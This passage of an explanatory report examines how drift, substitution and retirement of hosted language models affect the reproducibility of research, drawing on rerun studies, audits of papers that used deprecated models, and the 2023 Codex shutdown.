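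A research team can watch for such changes by sending the same test items at regular intervals. Suppose the newspaper team keeps 1,000 articles that people have already labelled and has GPT-4o label them in March and again in June. Between the two dates, 70 labels go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If these were only ordinary run-to-run flips, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results like these, compares them:

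(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) ≈ 8.2

A value this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the team has good evidence that the service changed. If 70 labels had moved in each direction, the team would have found nothing with this test, because accuracy would be the same. They would then need to know how many labels normally differ between two runs on the same day. If the usual number is 30, 140 changes would be suspicious even with identical accuracy.

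This kind of monitoring has to begin before the change. It also can't identify the cause, which could be new weights, a different hidden prompt or a faulty server.

A service may also be running a different model from the one it names. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) cites *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) for the point that different routes to a model can differ in version, default settings and even which model answers. It also cites *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) on "shadow APIs", some of which claim to offer a leading model but serve another. Researchers who used such a service could report in good faith the model name they were given and still be wrong about what produced their data. Dong and colleagues found that no major publication venue asks authors, in its checklist,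 to record the route they used.

With an open-weight model, an auditor can run the published weights and compare the outputs with the provider's. If both used identical hardware and software with deterministic routines, any difference would reveal a problem. *DiFR* explains that an honest provider's output can also differ, because real services use varied hardware and custom software. The auditor therefore has to decide how much difference is too much. An auditor cannot make this comparison with a closed model, because only the responses are available.

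Bo Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether prompt token counts, which many services return with each response, can identify models of the same family. Two services that split text into tokens in the same way should return the same counts, apart from a constant difference if one adds a longer hidden prompt. Chen sent 30 texts to pairs of services and measured how often the difference in counts was constant. The test correctly separated models of the same family from unrelated ones on all 12 pairs used to develop it.

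The test did much worse on 12 new pairs. Half could not be tested, mostly because services limited the number of requests or omitted token counts. Among the other six, the test correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related ones. With so few pairs, the true detection rate could be from 15% to 85%.

The method is even less suited to detecting drift. GLM 5.3 Flash and GLM 5.2 got a perfect matching score, so a provider could replace one with the other without changing the counts. A dishonest service could also invent the numbers.

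### The same data, a different model

When a provider retires GPT-4o, a team that wants to label more articles has to use another model. Both models might agree with human readers on about 90% of articles and still lead to opposite conclusions about a trend in the articles.

To see how, let *p* be the true share of hostile articles. Let *s* be the share of hostile articles that the model correctly labels hostile, and *c* the share of other articles that it correctly labels not hostile. The share it labels hostile is then

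s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Suppose 20% of articles were hostile in both halves of the decade. The model has *s* = 0.80 throughout, but its *c* falls from 0.95 for the older articles to 0.90 for the newer ones, perhaps because it mistakes recent slang for hostility. It labels 20% of the older articles hostile and 24% of the newer ones. With 5,000 articles in each half, that difference is nearly five times its standard error, so the team would report a clear rise in hostility that never happened. The model's accuracy is 92% for the older articles and 88% for the newer ones, which many researchers would consider good.

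Errors that stay the same over time cause the opposite problem, making real changes look smaller. If *s* is always 0.80 and *c* always 0.95, the measured change is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75 of the true one. A real rise of 10 points appears as 7.5, and a small rise may no longer be statistically significant.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such errors change conclusions. The study ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, at temperature zero and with five to seven prompts per task. The models, which included versions of GPT-4o and open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, produced 13 million labels in total.

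The team then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each comparison once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a result from model labels as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

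The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time for the most capable models tested and about 50% of the time for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, so a researcher who always reported "no difference" without looking at the data would also be wrong 50% of the time. The smallest models were therefore no more useful for reaching a conclusion than ignoring the texts. Even the most capable models were wrong far too often for researchers to use them as a measuring instrument without checking.

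The risk varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology with some models. It was highest for borderline results, with error rates approaching 70% when the *p* value was close to 0.05. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, and a model's measured accuracy explained only 8%. Choosing the model with the best accuracy score is therefore not enough, as the example of the two decades suggests, because the score does not measure how the errors are divided between the two groups of texts.

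Although prompts explained little of the average risk, a dishonest researcher could have tried the available models and prompts until one combination gave the desired result. This could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, hidden real differences in 98.1% of cases and reversed them in 68.3%. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. If each of the 90 combinations of 18 models and five prompts had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. The combinations are not independent, because they all label the same texts, but the calculation shows why researchers should report every model and prompt they tried.

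For several reasons, these results do not establish that a third of published studies using these models are wrong. Baumann and colleagues reused published labelling tasks but created many of the hypotheses themselves, for example by comparing texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that do not. About half of the hypotheses used information from the original datasets, such as an author's sex. The human labels can also be wrong, and a small change in the data can make a result gain or lose statistical significance without changing the estimate much. On the other hand, the team removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which probably made the task easier for the models than in an ordinary study.

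The 31% figure is also not the chance that replacing one model with another will reverse a finding, which depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Models that make the same mistakes will agree even when both are wrong. If each model had a 31% error rate and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree about whether there was a significant difference in roughly 43% of cases (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence when there is reason to think they make different mistakes, and researchers can check this directly by comparing both with human labels.

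Such checks are far from universal. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested models on social science labelling or gave advice about it. Of the 85 that recommended using models, 48 did not address validation. The error rate fell as the difference between the groups grew, so the danger is smaller for large effects. Most reasonably accurate models would probably detect a doubling of hostile coverage over the decade, but if it had risen only from 20% to 22%, the result could easily depend on which model the team used.

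## Attempts to rerun published studies

Changes to a hosted model do not necessarily undermine the studies that used it, and a study may be impossible to repeat for other reasons. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. The studies came from the 2024 editions of two leading conferences, the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and Automated Software Engineering (ASE).

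### From 85 papers to five reruns

The team searched about 425 ICSE papers and found 78 that ran experiments with large language models. Few of these came with usable code, so the team added seven ASE papers that had a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for sharing code and data.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Ran relevant experiments (78 from ICSE, 7 from ASE) | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
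| Seemed to have complete, runnable code and data | 18 |
| Ran, in some cases after repairs | 5 |
| Matched fully | 0 |
| Matched partly | 2 |
| Did not match | 3 |

None of the five attempts therefore succeeded. The team produced no new results for the other 64 papers that used OpenAI models, so it could not tell whether their original results were right.

The team repeated four of the five experiments 30 times each and stopped the other after 15 runs because of the cost. It then estimated the range that should contain 95% of runs and counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell within that range.

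| Task | Model in the rerun | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between programming languages | gpt-4-0613 (original snapshot not stated) | From Python, 79.9% of translations worked originally, against 46–55% in the reruns |
| Summarising code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 (original snapshot not stated) | No original figure inside the range |
| Writing search patterns for text | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 (original used a June 2023 version) | 5 of 26 figures inside the range |
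| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 (original snapshot not stated) | About two-thirds of figures inside the range |
| Extracting structure from computer logs | No substitution reported | 25 of 32 figures inside the range |

A full match was a hard test to pass. Suppose a study reports 26 figures, and each has an independent 5% chance of landing outside its range by luck. The chance of at least one miss is

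1 − 0.95^26 ≈ 0.74

so even a perfectly stable model would usually fail. But luck would produce only one or two misses out of 26, and the study of search patterns had 21.

Noisy results also passed the test more easily. For one prompt in the security study, any precision (the share of warnings that were correct) from 53% to 81% would have counted as a match. One of the log study's scores varied so little that an original value of 0.881 failed because it fell outside the range of 0.896 to 0.902, a difference few readers would care about.

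Neither problem explains the gap in code translation, where the best of the 15 runs translating from Python reached only 56%. The original researchers may have used an earlier GPT-4 snapshot. The team also had to assemble the software that runs the translated programs, and a difference from the original setup could make working code fail. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

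Rerunning the code summary study changed its main finding as well as its numbers. The original study reported that adding certain facts about the code to the prompt improved the summaries. In the reruns, this still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the newer snapshot needs different prompts. If so, the original finding may have been true of the older model but not useful for working with its successor.

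Five studies are too few to give a reliable success rate. With zero successes in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 1 − 0.025^(1/5), or about 52%. That calculation assumes a random sample, but these were the five papers whose materials worked. The team also chose not to ask the original authors for help, which kept the test independent but probably reduced the number of studies it could run.

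### Why reruns fail

Missing materials were the main obstacle. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. These 50 papers, 59% of the sample, could not have been rerun whatever kind of model the researchers had used.

The 18 papers that looked usable had other faults, often several. Six had missing files, six did not specify which versions of other software they needed, five had errors in their code and five relied on retired models. Of the five that relied on retired models, two were among the studies that the team reran in part. The other three also had broken code or needed another service that had closed. Even if OpenAI had kept every model online, all 13 studies that failed to run might therefore still have failed.

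Eight of the 85 papers identified their model only by a label such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Fifty described their prompts, but only 29 gave the temperature and only 14 gave other settings such as top_p.

Angermeir and colleagues conclude that the retirement of models was the only problem specific to commercial models. That is a fair explanation of why code would not run, but too narrow an explanation of why results differed. Four of the five reruns may have used a different snapshot from the original study. Authors who don't name their snapshot are at fault, but the omission does more harm with a closed model, whose old snapshots may no longer be available. Randomness affects open-weight models too, although researchers who run those models themselves can largely remove it. The reruns do not show how much of each difference came from the snapshot, the settings or chance.

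A much larger survey also found that missing code was about as common as restricted access. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 by hand for faults that would hinder a rerun, but did not attempt any reruns. Only 85 papers, or 13.3%, had none of these faults. Restricted access or unclear licensing affected 35.9%, missing or broken code 35.5%, and missing version details 32.2%. Of the 477 links to shared code that the team examined, 19 were broken or private and 64 led to incomplete or unusable materials.

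The share of papers with code faults fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025, while the share missing version details rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise partly to proprietary APIs, which is plausible, but their category also covers datasets and ordinary software without version numbers. Their sample also changed in 2024, from a wider mix of venues to papers almost entirely from three top conferences.

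The categories are also rough. The team's definition of a "model" fault includes missing prompts, yet the team reports 199 papers without exact prompts and only 59 with model faults. The survey is better evidence that faults are widespread than of exactly how common each one is.

Angermeir and colleagues found that about half the papers with ACM's badge for reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. Siddiq and colleagues examined 34 badged papers from 2025 and found that half lacked some version details.

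### Reruns on the original snapshot

A rerun can produce almost the same results as the original study if the original model snapshot is still available and the authors have shared their materials. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache et al., 2026) repeated most of FeedbackEval, a study of how well models fix faulty Python code when given different kinds of feedback. GPT-4o fixed 55.6% of the programs at the first attempt, compared with 56.4% originally, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 60.2%, compared with 60.8%. The output of failed tests was again the most useful feedback overall for both models.

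The team finished its Claude runs before Anthropic deprecated the snapshot, but it could not repeat an experiment on 100 randomly chosen tasks because the original authors had not published the list of tasks or the accompanying tests.

The averages were close, but some individual results changed more. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate with test output fell from 85.6% to 78.7%, a difference of about 11 tasks. In the rerun, telling the model only that the code was wrong worked slightly better than showing it the failed tests, which would have led to a different conclusion for that set of tasks.

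In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) reran a study that had asked GPT-4 to find security flaws in 142 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. They compared a rerun on the original snapshot, gpt-4-0613, with reruns on other models. Averaged over nine types of flaw, the original snapshot found 90% of the flaws in the rerun and 88% in the original study. Its precision was 24% in the rerun and 23% in the original.

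The team then gave the same prompts and contracts to four open-weight models. Gemma 3 found 83% of the flaws and Qwen 3.5 found 75%, but RWKV-7 found 30% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite found 29%. Two more models got stuck in repetitive loops and gave no usable answers. Researchers who had only DeepSeek-V2-Lite might have wrongly concluded that the original GPT-4 result was inaccurate.

Angermeir and colleagues also used this snapshot for code translation, where their results fell far below the published ones. Unlike the smart contract study, which named gpt-4-0613, the translation study did not name a snapshot. A change of snapshot is therefore a more likely explanation for the translation gap, though still unproven.

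These two successes are weak evidence of how often reruns work. Lalonde and colleagues chose FeedbackEval partly because it came with reusable materials, which most of the 85 conference papers lacked.

### A study that its author could no longer rerun

Even the original researcher may have only a few weeks to repeat a study. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the rules and conditions in a prompt. The measurements ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked again on 17 August, ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available, including four of the eight in the ranking.

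The commercial service that Sarkar measured had withdrawn these open models, but others could still run the same weights elsewhere.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and used them to recheck the analysis without needing the models. Several conclusions failed. For example, combining repeated measurements by a different but equally reasonable rule changed the scores of four of the eight models, and only the bottom of the ranking was secure.

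An earlier version of the study mistakenly described models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the study's program timed out after 60 seconds, which may be too short for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The time limit is the most likely cause of the error. Sarkar could not confirm this because the models had been retired, and withdrew the claim that they were inaccessible.

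### Political science and medicine

Political scientists have mostly rerun the labelling step of a study, as in the newspaper example. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) repeated the same labelling tasks over several months with several models. The labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance, according to a summary by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. Labels from proprietary models varied more between rounds than those from human crowd workers, while labels from a locally installed Llama model varied less.

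Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that this comparison used several models but only one pool of workers, and that three separate groups of research assistants might also disagree. But in their own tests on three datasets, the choice of labelling method could turn a positive relationship into a negative one, which supports the underlying concern.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose judging a rerun by whether it recovers the same distribution of results. For example, a team using a model to label newspaper articles would label them many times and publish the distribution of trends it found. A second team's rerun would succeed if its distribution matched. This is a better test than demanding identical labels, and it avoids comparing many new runs with a single old one. They acknowledge that it would not reveal an error the model makes every time.

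Switching models does not always change a study's results. In management research, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) reports that every closed model tested had at least one open-weight replacement with no statistically detectable difference in performance. Researchers would still have to find that replacement, and a difference too small for the test to detect could matter in a larger study.

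A dispute over searching the medical literature shows how a failed rerun can mislead. Systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a medical question, depend on long database queries built with AND, OR and NOT. In 2023, researchers tested whether ChatGPT could write these queries. The best of their basic prompts produced queries that found about 50% of the relevant papers in one collection of reviews. In *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work with newer GPT models and open ones. With the same prompt, a GPT-3.5 model's queries found only 14%.

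In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) traced much of the difference to changes in the method. The original researchers had checked for malformed queries and replaced them, but the second team had not, so many of its queries retrieved nothing. The second team had also required a different output format and, for one technique, used a random example instead of the best one. When Wang and colleagues restored the missing steps and ran the same GPT-3.5 snapshot as the second team, the queries found 51%.

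This was not an exact reproduction, because the original study had used the ChatGPT website in January 2023 with settings that nobody recorded. Some of the other prompts also worked far better in the rerun than before. Wang and colleagues were defending their own earlier study, but their rerun shows that the 14% was not good evidence against the original claim. The claim may still be of limited practical use, since queries written by human experts found 84% of the relevant papers.

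## Counts of papers that rest on closed and retired models

Researchers can list the models used in thousands of papers and check whether each is still available, to estimate how many published results depend on models that their owners have withdrawn or plan to withdraw. This is quicker than rerunning studies, which takes so long that researchers have done it for only a handful of papers.

### Natural language processing

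The largest count covers natural language processing, a field that both uses and studies language models. In November 2026 Dong and colleagues published an audit of 74,029 papers from 2018 onwards in the ACL Anthology, the open archive of the field's main conferences, journals and workshops. They gave the text of each paper, without its bibliography, to the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B and asked it to list every model the researchers had run, leaving out those the paper only cited. They then matched the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the companies' own deprecation and shutdown dates, with a cut-off of 24 June 2026.

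To check the extraction, the team compared the 425 models that Gemma had listed for 100 papers with the papers themselves and found an average accuracy of 94.6%. This catches models that Gemma added by mistake, but not ones it left out. The team also had a second open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, repeat the extraction on every paper, and the results agreed 96.7% of the time. That gives some reassurance about omissions, although both models could have missed the same obscure names.

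In all, 20,575 papers used at least one closed model from the three companies. That is 27.8% of the whole archive and 47.8% of the papers published since 2023. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the 20,575.

Of these papers, 71.6% used at least one deprecated model, 34.3% used at least one that the provider had already shut down, and 1,348 papers (6.6%) used only closed models that had been shut down. The first figure is easy to misread, because customers can go on using a deprecated model until its shutdown date. The three figures also overlap, since every paper in the smallest group is in the other two as well. Subtracting one from another gives separate groups:

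| Status of the paper's closed models in June 2026 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |
| At least one shut down, but not all known to be | 5,719 | 27.8% |
| None known to be shut down, at least one deprecated | 7,656 | 37.2% |
| None known to be deprecated | 3,106 | 15.1% |
| No model name precise enough to date | 2,746 | 13.3% |

A paper that used only text-davinci-003, which OpenAI shut down in January 2024, belongs in the first row. If it compared text-davinci-003 with GPT-4o, it belongs in the second row, because another team could still repeat the GPT-4o half. A paper that used only gpt-4-0613 belongs in the third row. Anyone with an OpenAI account could still have rerun it in June, but OpenAI had set a date for the model's shutdown.

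The third row should soon be empty, because every model on Dong and colleagues' list that was deprecated in June was due to shut down by 11 December 2026. If the three companies keep to those dates, the share of these papers that used at least one shut-down model will have risen from 34.3% to about 71.6% in under six months. The last snapshots of GPT-4o, which 6,502 of the papers used, are due to shut down a month later.

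A single announcement can make these figures jump. Dong and colleagues describe the trend as accelerating because the number of papers with a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. But most of that increase is probably due to OpenAI's announcement on 22 April 2026 that it would retire the last snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are among the most used models in the archive.

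A shutdown may also be slightly less final than the audit implies. Dong and colleagues write that nobody can rerun the experiments in the first row through any official interface, but OpenAI defines a shutdown as covering only its standard API. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards through its sales team. Few academic groups are likely to do that to check someone else's paper.

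### Missing snapshot names

Models are hard to date when authors give only the family name. Dong and colleagues found 56,359 mentions of closed models in the 20,575 papers, and only 14% named an exact snapshot. More than a quarter were too vague to match to any dated release, often because the authors wrote only "ChatGPT".

For names such as "GPT-4", the team used the retirement dates of the whole family, reasoning that providers typically discontinue a line all at once, but their own list has exceptions. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in March 2026 but kept the June 2023 snapshot running until at least July. In June 2026, only the first of the three GPT-4o snapshots had a shutdown date. A paper that names "GPT-4" as its only closed model could therefore belong in the first or third row of the table. Dong and colleagues call their results lower bounds because they left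 out mentions they could not date. But wrong dates for family names could raise or lower the figures, so 34.3% is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

The providers' notices can be unclear too. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email reposted on the company's developer forum, listed the alias gpt-4-turbo for shutdown without naming the snapshot behind it. A forum member pointed out that gpt-4-1106-preview, which the email listed for shutdown in October 2026, had already stopped working in March. Dong and colleagues list it as still running in July.

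Software engineering papers leave out snapshots about as often. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) examined 286 papers and found that 92% named the model but only 16% gave an exact version, defined as a snapshot or date. The 16% is a share of papers rather than of mentions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14%. Authors were evidently willing to report other details, since 70% of the papers included at least some prompts word for word.

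The omission does less harm for a model such as GPT-4o mini, which has only one dated snapshot on OpenAI's list.

Even careful researchers can be describing an old system by the time their paper appears. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 studies, includes one by Cheung and Zhang on how GPT-4o describes the nature of science. They queried the model through a ChatGPT subscription on 25 October 2024 and published on 11 February 2026, more than 15 months later. Patel and colleagues tested successive GPT models on medical cases and published when their GPT-5 snapshot was about five months old. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2 by then, but the paper gave dated identifiers for every model tested, so readers knew exactly which ones the results described.

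### Biomedicine

In September 2026 a second group, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, counted language models in biomedical research for *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for abstracts that named a specific language model and described using it. They dropped names too general to be dated, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and kept the 50 most common models, which left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers.

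Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were consumer products, such as Microsoft Copilot, that have no published versions to track. In 41.6% of all mentions, the provider had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years of publication.

Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it, so their readers could never repeat the work on the same model. Across all models, 256 mentions, or 2.9%, appeared after the model's retirement.

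The 41.6% is already too low. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates, OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which together account for 1,426 mentions. Both are now due to shut down on 14 January 2027. If all of those papers had appeared less than two years before that date, the share would be

(3,715 + 1,426) / 8,931 ≈ 58%

Some of them appeared earlier, so the updated figure for these two models is between 42% and 58%. It is probably in the upper part of that range, because 72% of all mentions date from 2025 or the first quarter of 2026.

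The commercial share is less certain, because the team read only abstracts. A doctor who tests GPT-4 on exam questions will probably name it in the abstract, but one who uses Llama to tidy patient records before the main analysis may name it only in the methods section. The 77.7% is therefore the commercial share of model mentions in biomedical abstracts, which may differ from the share among the models researchers use. Because it counts mentions, a paper that compares five models counts five times.

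The write-up's abstract gives a median of 538 days between publication and retirement, while the results section gives a mean of 546. Both can be correct, and both are about 18 months, but they exclude every model with no retirement date. The write-up also gives conflicting end dates for the search (March and July 2026) and conflicting numbers of abstracts (61,077 and 65,955). None of this is likely to change the main result much.

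### Why another count found mostly open-weight models

An earlier and much broader count seems to contradict both of these. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, found that 92% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open-weight. They collected 268,694 papers that cited any of 1,942 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the researchers had used the cited model, retrained it or only mentioned it. Counting every citation as use would have overstated adoption by 141%.

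Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a model. Language models made up only 23% of the adoptions in this study, and vision models 65%. The most used model in medicine was ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, and in chemistry it was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can download both. A radiologist who uses ResNet to sort scans counts as a user of open-weight AI in this study but does not appear in Wolfrath and colleagues' data.

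The counts also cover different years, since Trišović and colleagues' data end in 2024, before most of the biomedical mentions. Trišović and colleagues found that use of closed models grew by 336% a year from 2020 through 2023, compared with 20% for open-weight models. Over three years, those rates multiply closed use by about 83 and open use by about 1.7, a change that an average over the whole period since 2019 hides.

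The method also favours models that have a paper to cite, because the study could not detect the use of a model launched only with a blog post or a software release. Of the 1,942 models, 1,556 came with a publication.

Differences between fields explain less of the gap than one might expect. Even in linguistics, the field closest to Dong and colleagues' archive, 87% of adopted models were open-weight. That figure includes BERT and similar small language models from before ChatGPT, which Dong and colleagues put in a separate category.

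The results also depend on whether a study counts papers or models. Dong and colleagues would count a paper that compares GPT-4 with four open-weight models as one that uses a closed model, but a count of models would include one closed model and four open-weight ones. At the field's three main conferences since 2023, 69% of papers used an open-weight large language model and 58% used a closed one, so at least 27% used both. Across the archive, slightly more papers used open-weight large language models (22,883) than closed ones (20,575).

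The headline figures therefore conflict less than they appear to. Over the past decade, most scientists who used a pretrained model used one they could keep a copy of, usually for images or proteins. Researchers who work with text have relied heavily on closed models since 2023, often alongside open-weight ones. The share of all science that depends on closed models in 2026 is unknown, because no study has covered every field with data that recent.

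### How long researchers keep using a model

A model's retirement would matter less if researchers had already stopped using it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measured how quickly researchers stop using models. It counted the papers that used each of 62 language models released from 2019 to 2023, year by year, to the end of 2025.

For each model, Trišović scaled the yearly counts so that the highest was 1, then fitted a curve to them:

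use = a + b × age + c × age²

If *c* is negative, a model's use rises and then falls, peaking at an age of −b / (2c) years. For models released in 2022, *b* was 1.05 and *c* was −0.26, which puts the peak at 2.0 years. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak.

Models released in 2019 took an average of 4.0 years to peak, while those released in 2023 took 1.5. Across the 57 models with a clear rise and fall, time to peak was 27% shorter and lifespan 23% shorter for each later year of release.

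The direction of this trend is more certain than its size. The newest models have only three yearly counts each, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit any three points exactly. When Trišović kept only models with at least four years of data, time to peak fell by 18% a year instead of 27%. The method also relies on citations, and researchers may stop citing a tool once it becomes routine. That would make older models seem to have faded sooner than they did, so the true shortening could be larger.

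Nearly all of these models are open-weight, including 53 of the 55 in one of the main comparisons. Their use fell even though developers could not have shut down the copies that researchers had downloaded. The models that papers rely on would therefore lose popularity even if no provider ever retired one. Trišović thinks newer models probably replaced the older ones, although the data do not show the cause.

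Researchers can still check results from a model that has become less popular, as long as they can run it. In 2025, six years after its release, GPT-2 was used in 78% as many published papers as in its best year. For SciBERT, a small model trained on scientific text, the figure was 52%. Anyone can still download the weights of both models.

Providers can also retire a closed model before its use in published research would normally peak. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet one year after the date of its snapshot, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 after 16 months. If researchers take up these models at the pace of those released in 2023, use in published papers would peak at about 18 months, so many of the papers would appear after the model had been retired. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot had a much longer planned life of 40 months, long enough for many researchers to have moved to newer models.

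Three of these studies themselves relied on closed models that are due to be retired soon. Wolfrath and colleagues extracted their data with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and both of Trišović's studies used GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI plans to shut down both models on 14 January 2027, after which outsiders will be unable to repeat those steps exactly. Dong and colleagues recorded the exact version of Gemma they had downloaded, so others can rerun their extraction.

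### Exposed papers and wrong papers

These counts measure how many papers used a model that outsiders can no longer run, or soon won't be able to run. They do not measure how many findings are false, because a finding can be right or wrong whether or not the model behind it has been retired. For example, the wrong conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' labelling experiments had nothing to do with retirement.

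The counts also do not show how exposed each paper is. Dong and colleagues recorded whether a paper used a closed model but not what for. A paper that used GPT-4 to produce all its data would count the same as one that used it for a single row in a comparison table and took its main results from a model the authors had trained themselves. The team also did not record whether authors had saved the model's outputs, which can be enough to recheck an analysis, as Sarkar's study of model rankings showed.

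Many of the exposed papers would be hard to rerun anyway. In Angermeir and colleagues' sample of software engineering papers, 59% had no usable code or data. If the same were true of the 1,348 papers whose closed models have all been retired, nobody could rerun about 800 of them even if every model were still online. Retirement would then be the deciding obstacle for at most about 550. This is a rough guess because it applies a rate from another field, and the number will grow as more models shut down in late 2026 and early 2027.

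## Case reports: models withdrawn by their owners

Three withdrawals show in detail how losing a hosted model affects research: OpenAI's Codex in 2023, the GPT-4 generation in 2026, and Perspective, a Google service that closes at the end of 2026. In each case the owner made the decision without a government order. These cases can't show how often withdrawals do harm, because researchers who lose a model halfway through a study tend to write about it, while those who had already finished with it have no reason to.

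### Codex, March 2023

OpenAI introduced Codex, a family of models for writing computer code, as a free limited beta in 2021. One of them, code-davinci-002, was also good at ordinary language, and many researchers studying how to word prompts used it. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users by email that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. OpenAI said it was doing so because the newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding and closing Codex would let it invest more in its latest models. A user posted the email in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*

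Kapoor and Narayanan, who also criticised the prime-number test of GPT-4, responded that week with the post *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They had found 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They called this a likely undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere or still in draft. But an abstract can mention Codex even if the researchers never ran it. About 100 papers is a reasonable estimate, but the count does not support the post's claim that "hundreds" of papers would stop being reproducible.

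OpenAI recommended switching to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but forum users pointed out that it accepted only about half as much text and took requests only in chat format. It also lacked Codex's insert mode, which filled gaps in existing code. A software company could adapt its product to these differences, but a researcher comparing ten ways of wording a prompt needed the model to stay the same for the comparison to work. On Twitter, jkronand (2023) described writing a tutorial, run entirely on code-davinci-002, that combined recent prompting techniques to show how they raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems.

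The notice also arrived while some studies were in progress. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports on laboratory sessions that were under way when the email came. Switching models would have given later participants a different system from earlier ones. The paper says the original deadline would have seriously compromised the results. It advises against using proprietary models for such work, but acknowledges that the alternatives need GPUs that many teams lack.

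After the complaints, OpenAI partly reversed its decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, 2023). Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the company had not explained who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and that it promised access only "for a limited period of time".

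That period probably lasted about ten months. The team studying beginning programmers gives the new end date as early 2024. OpenAI's July 2023 list of older models due to close on 4 January 2024 doesn't include code-davinci-002, so the exact day is uncertain. The extension may not have helped everyone. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (November 2023) describes the model as already discontinued and its authors' earlier paper as difficult to reproduce.

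OpenAI said in its defence that Codex had been a free beta with tight usage limits from the start, and so was never one of its widely available models. Some researchers had seen the risk. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) notes that Codex was free for research as of June 2022 but that this might not last, so the team released the model's outputs along with their own code. But three days is short notice even for a beta, and many researchers had no other way to use a model of this kind.

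Longer notice would have protected the studies still under way, but not those already finished. OpenAI gave six months' notice before it shut down text-davinci-003, another model popular with researchers, in January 2024. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich (2024), who reported that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study.

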